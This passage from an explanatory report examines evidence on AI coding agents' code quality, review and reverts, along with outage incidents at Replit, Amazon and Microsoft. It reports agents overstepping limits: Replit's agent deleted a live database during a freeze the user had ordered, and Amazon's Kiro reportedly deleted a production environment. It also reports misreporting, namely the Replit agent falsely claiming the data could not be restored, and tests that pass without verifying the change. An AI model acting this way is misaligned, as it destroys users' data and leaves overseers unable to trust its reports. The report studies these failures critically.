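Tests can also pass without checking whether a change did what it was meant to do. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to make programs faster. Of 30 such changes that projects had merged, nine brought no significant gain or worsened performance on the main workload. In 17 of the 28 cases with usable tests, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code, so they were no evidence of a speed-up. Nearly half of the merged changes altered the program's behaviour on inputs their tests didn't cover.

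### Twice as many changes at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The company gave its developers AI tools without spending limits. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

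By the end of the period, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. The share of pull requests it merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts also fell slightly.

Review changed much more. The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half:

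| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

It would be easy to conclude that the lost human review had been unnecessary, since reverts did not rise. But for a revert to happen, somebody has to notice a fault, trace it to a particular change, and decide to undo that change instead of repairing it. With less human review, fewer people are in a position to do the first two. Here is an invented example of how the revert rate can then stay level while the code gets worse:

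| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in a month | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Faulty changes | 100 (10%) | 400 (20%) |
| Faults that somebody traces to a change | 20 (one in five) | 40 (one in ten) |
| Changes reverted, if the team reverts half of those | 10 | 20 |
| Revert rate | 1% | 1% |

Agents may also make reverts less common, because a team has less reason to undo a change if an agent can write a fix in ten minutes. Fast growth in the volume of work also lowers the revert rate, because reverts of last month's changes are divided by this month's larger total.

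He and colleagues are cautious for similar reasons, treating the flat rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but pointing out that reverts miss many defects and incidents. They estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer was opening 1.8 times as many pull requests overall as without AI, with 1.4 times as many reverts and 2.6 times as many bug fixes. They could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old bugs or new ones. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, which is mildly reassuring.

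The payment agent's longer timeout would probably have counted as a success in these records, since nobody would have had a reason to revert it.

### Later fixes to merged code

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked directly for repairs, by searching for bug fixes that were merged within 30 days of an agent's change and edited at least one of the same files. Of 4,505 merged changes by agents, 22.9% had such a follow-up. Two of the researchers and a language model then judged whether each follow-up repaired something the first change had introduced. Counting only those that did lowered the share to 4.5%.

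Agents' changes needed fixing more often than people's. Over the same months, 3.7% of agents' changes had a confirmed fix, compared with 2.3% of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39).

These rates are best read as a minimum, because they exclude faults that nobody found within a month and repairs made in a different file. If an engineer restored the shop's refunds by raising the scheduler's ten-second limit, for example, the change might well be in a file the payment agent never touched.

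The agent that made the original change also opened 69.6% of the confirmed fixes. This figure doesn't measure how often agents catch their own mistakes, because the records list only who submitted each fix. A user may have found the fault and asked the agent to fix it.

In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) found signs of a revert within 90 days for 6.1% of Codex's changes, 14.5% of those by the agent Devin and 11.5% of people's. The other three agents did not differ significantly from people. Codex had the lowest revert rate in this study, although it had the highest rate of confirmed fixes in the study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, which drew on the same collection of pull requests.

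Kraishan's comparison has weaknesses that could explain part of this. The human changes came from 810 projects, but at least 8,000 of the 17,756 Codex changes came from other projects, which may revert less often. Kraishan also identified reverts by searching the history of each change's most-edited file for commit messages that mention them. This search could count the revert of an unrelated change to that file, and it misses faulty code that somebody rewrote without mentioning a revert.

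*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed individual lines of code in 182 projects for a year. Developers changed or removed agents' lines about as often as people's, but they fixed faults in agents' lines at a 46% higher rate. Across projects, an increase of ten percentage points in the share of changes merged without review went with about 6% more maintenance of agents' code. Projects that skip reviews may have other bad habits, so this doesn't prove that review would have prevented the extra maintenance.

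### How the method decides the answer

In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested how much such results depend on the researchers' choices. They compared how long agents' and people's lines of code lasted, using 88 versions of the analysis and 854,139 lines from 215 projects.

Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly GitHub Copilot, lasted longer than people's code or about as long in nearly every version of the analysis. Devin works with less supervision, and developers seemed to change its lines sooner than people's in 15 of 22 versions that compared lines across projects. But those versions treated every line as separate evidence, although a single commit that reorganises a file can change 500 lines at once. When the researchers allowed for lines from the same project changing together, only three versions still showed a difference,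 no more than they found after shuffling the labels at random.

The reason for a change is also hard to establish. Many studies look for words such as "fix" in the commit message, but a developer may write "fix formatting" as well as "fix crash". Rahman and colleagues measured how well classifiers agreed with human labels, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Keyword rules scored 0.38 and language models scored about 0.7, close to the agreement between two people. When Rahman's team applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, the finding about corrective changes depended on which classifier they used. Xia and Miller had combined keyword rules with a language model, and reported agreement of 0.94 with one author's labels for 100 commits.

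Even a perfect measure of how long code lasts would not measure whether the code is right. The payment service's longer timeout could stay in the program for years even if it is the wrong fix.

### An agent that ignored a freeze

Incident reports can show details that these statistics leave out, such as what the agent was allowed to do and who was watching. An early case that drew wide attention involved the coding agent of Replit, whose service builds and runs applications from a user's instructions. Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was using the agent in July 2025, reported that it had deleted his application's live database during a freeze, when he had told it to make no changes.

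The freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had permission to delete the data. Nothing checked the agent's decision before it took effect on the live database. A separate development database would have contained the damage, and Replit's chief executive promised to introduce one.

According to Lemkin, the agent also told him that it could not restore the data, but the restore worked when he tried it himself. This was a false report of failure, while most false reports in experiments have been of success, but in both cases someone other than the agent had to test the claim.

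### Two accounts of an outage at Amazon

In December 2025, a 13-hour outage hit part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, had caused it, according to Landymore's summary in *Amazon's Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages*. Four unnamed sources said that engineers had let Kiro make changes and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees also described an earlier outage involving another of Amazon's AI tools, and said that no second person had approved the change in either case.

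Amazon rejected the conclusion. It called the outage "user error, not AI error" and said it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved. By its account, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, but the engineer had broader permissions than usual. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* quotes a further statement from Amazon. In it, Amazon said the outage had affected one service, a tool for tracking costs, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in the statement that Kiro had deleted anything.

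The two accounts differ more on blame than on events. An agent may have chosen a destructive repair, and an engineer's permissions may have allowed the agent to make it. As Amazon argues, a person with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but nobody can tell whether the engineer would have chosen to delete the environment.

Whichever account is right, the access controls were the only check known to have applied, and they tested whether the action was permitted, not whether it was sensible. A second engineer who read the plan before Kiro ran it would have had a good chance of stopping it. Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to production, the live systems that customers use.

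In March 2026, after a series of outages, Amazon introduced a further rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for any change made with AI, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, which also relies on the Financial Times. An internal briefing had linked a "trend of incidents" to such changes and mentioned new uses of AI that did not yet have good safeguards.

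Both rules require a person to approve the agent's change before it reaches the live system, but they suit different mistakes. Almost any engineer would question a plan to delete an environment. The payment service's longer timeout looks harmless, and a senior engineer with many such changes to approve might let it through. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the extra reviews done by reviewers with twice the load were mostly approvals without comments. In a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-checking tools, 96% did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it.

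### What is missing from the count

Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Two outages can't settle this, because the error rate depends on how many changes the agents made to live systems. It would be one in 500 if they had made 1,000 changes, but one in 50,000 if they had made 100,000. A fair comparison would also need the rate for people doing similar work with similar permissions. Amazon's public statements give neither the number of agent changes nor the rate for people.

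News reports are also a skewed sample, because reporters cover deleted databases but not changes that work. Of the 4,505 merged changes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed for 30 days, 4,302 had no confirmed fix, and few people outside those projects will have heard of them. Some failures also go unreported, particularly the less noticeable ones. An agent's involvement also gives reporters an added reason to cover an outage that an engineer could have caused with the same command.

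What a well-documented incident can establish is that a certain kind of failure is possible, and which safeguard was missing.

### A fix that worked for three months

On 12 November 2026, a failure at Microsoft cut off email and other office services for users around the world. Some services were reportedly down for nearly 18 hours. The next day, before finishing its review, Microsoft said the problem was "not related to cyber or AI / agents", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Recovery Is Underway'* (2026). Its later explanations also describe an ordinary software fault. The case is still relevant to agents because the faulty change had passed much stronger checks than most agents' changes do.

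ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) gives Microsoft's explanation. In July, the company began installing a fix on its gateway servers, which pass users' requests on to services such as email. It released the fix in stages over several weeks, saw no problems, and then ran it worldwide for more than three months. But the fix contained a fault in how tasks wait for a shared resource. Under heavy load, the waiting tasks could pile up until a server stopped responding.

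Microsoft had tested the servers under load, mostly on weaker machines with fewer processor cores. The fault was worse on newer machines with more cores, although weaker hardware is the harder test for many faults.

American traffic then reached its daily peak while nearly 14% of these gateways' capacity was out of service. Traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting program, had also moved to the gateways about 15 hours earlier. Even without the Teams traffic, each remaining server had to carry about 16% more than usual. As servers failed, the system sent their traffic to the rest, and more of those failed. In less than two hours, more than 80% were unresponsive, and the rest faced about five times their usual share.

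Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) describes these three conditions as normal, even in combination, and says they would have caused no disruption without the fault. The three months of smooth running were therefore good evidence that the system could handle the conditions in those months, but not that it could handle a busier day. A load test on the newest machines that included the Teams traffic might have exposed the fault in July.

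The change was also hard to undo because Microsoft's usual rollback tools could not quickly remove a release that was months old, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*. Engineers had to build a new update that returned the code to its earlier state, and waiting traffic overloaded each server as it came back. An agent that undoes its latest change when things get worse, as *STRATUS* does, would have had no recent change to undo, because the cause was about 16 weeks old.

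Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) reports that no email was lost, because the system held messages and delivered them later. Another safeguard, meant to confine the failure to part of the network, did not work. Microsoft now plans to divide the gateways into smaller groups and change how it redistributes traffic.

Even a company's own explanation can change. Microsoft first blamed an earlier upgrade of network capacity, then a fix. On 16 November it blamed the missing 14% on an unrelated issue, and in its report four days later, it blamed the reduced capacity on planned maintenance.

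### Urgent patches in November 2026

Other outages in the same month had a disputed link to AI. The National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency, lost an internal communications system, and customers of Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase had trouble with their accounts. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the NSA and bank outages to badly installed security patches. AI models had been finding security holes much faster than before, and companies were hurrying to patch them.

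Brian Moynihan, Bank of America's chief executive, gave a similar explanation for recent banking glitches (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). Government officials were more cautious. In *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages*, Vicens and Anand (2026) quote the head of the American bank regulator calling the JPMorgan outage "an isolated incident". The director of national intelligence said there was no sign so far that the outages were related.

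None of these accounts shows that an agent wrote, tested or installed a patch that failed. AI may have only found the flaws the patches were meant to fix. Forlini doesn't settle how to divide the blame between people and AI, since it isn't clear what information the tools gave the people who approved the patches.

The public accounts also don't identify which tests the banks ran, though they suggest why testing may have been limited. According to the security company Qualys, Microsoft alone dealt with more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. The head of technology at another security company told Vicens and Anand that emergency patches can go into core systems within hours, often without the full cycle of tests. The banks' own staff were probably best placed to catch a bad patch, by trying it on a small part of the system first. Bank of America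 had 3,000 employees and 1,000 contractors working on flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

Waiting for better tests is also risky, because attackers can exploit a published vulnerability until someone patches it. Of about 100,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026, attackers are known to have used 1,363, or roughly one in 70. A bank could take its time testing most patches if it knew in advance which vulnerabilities attackers would use.
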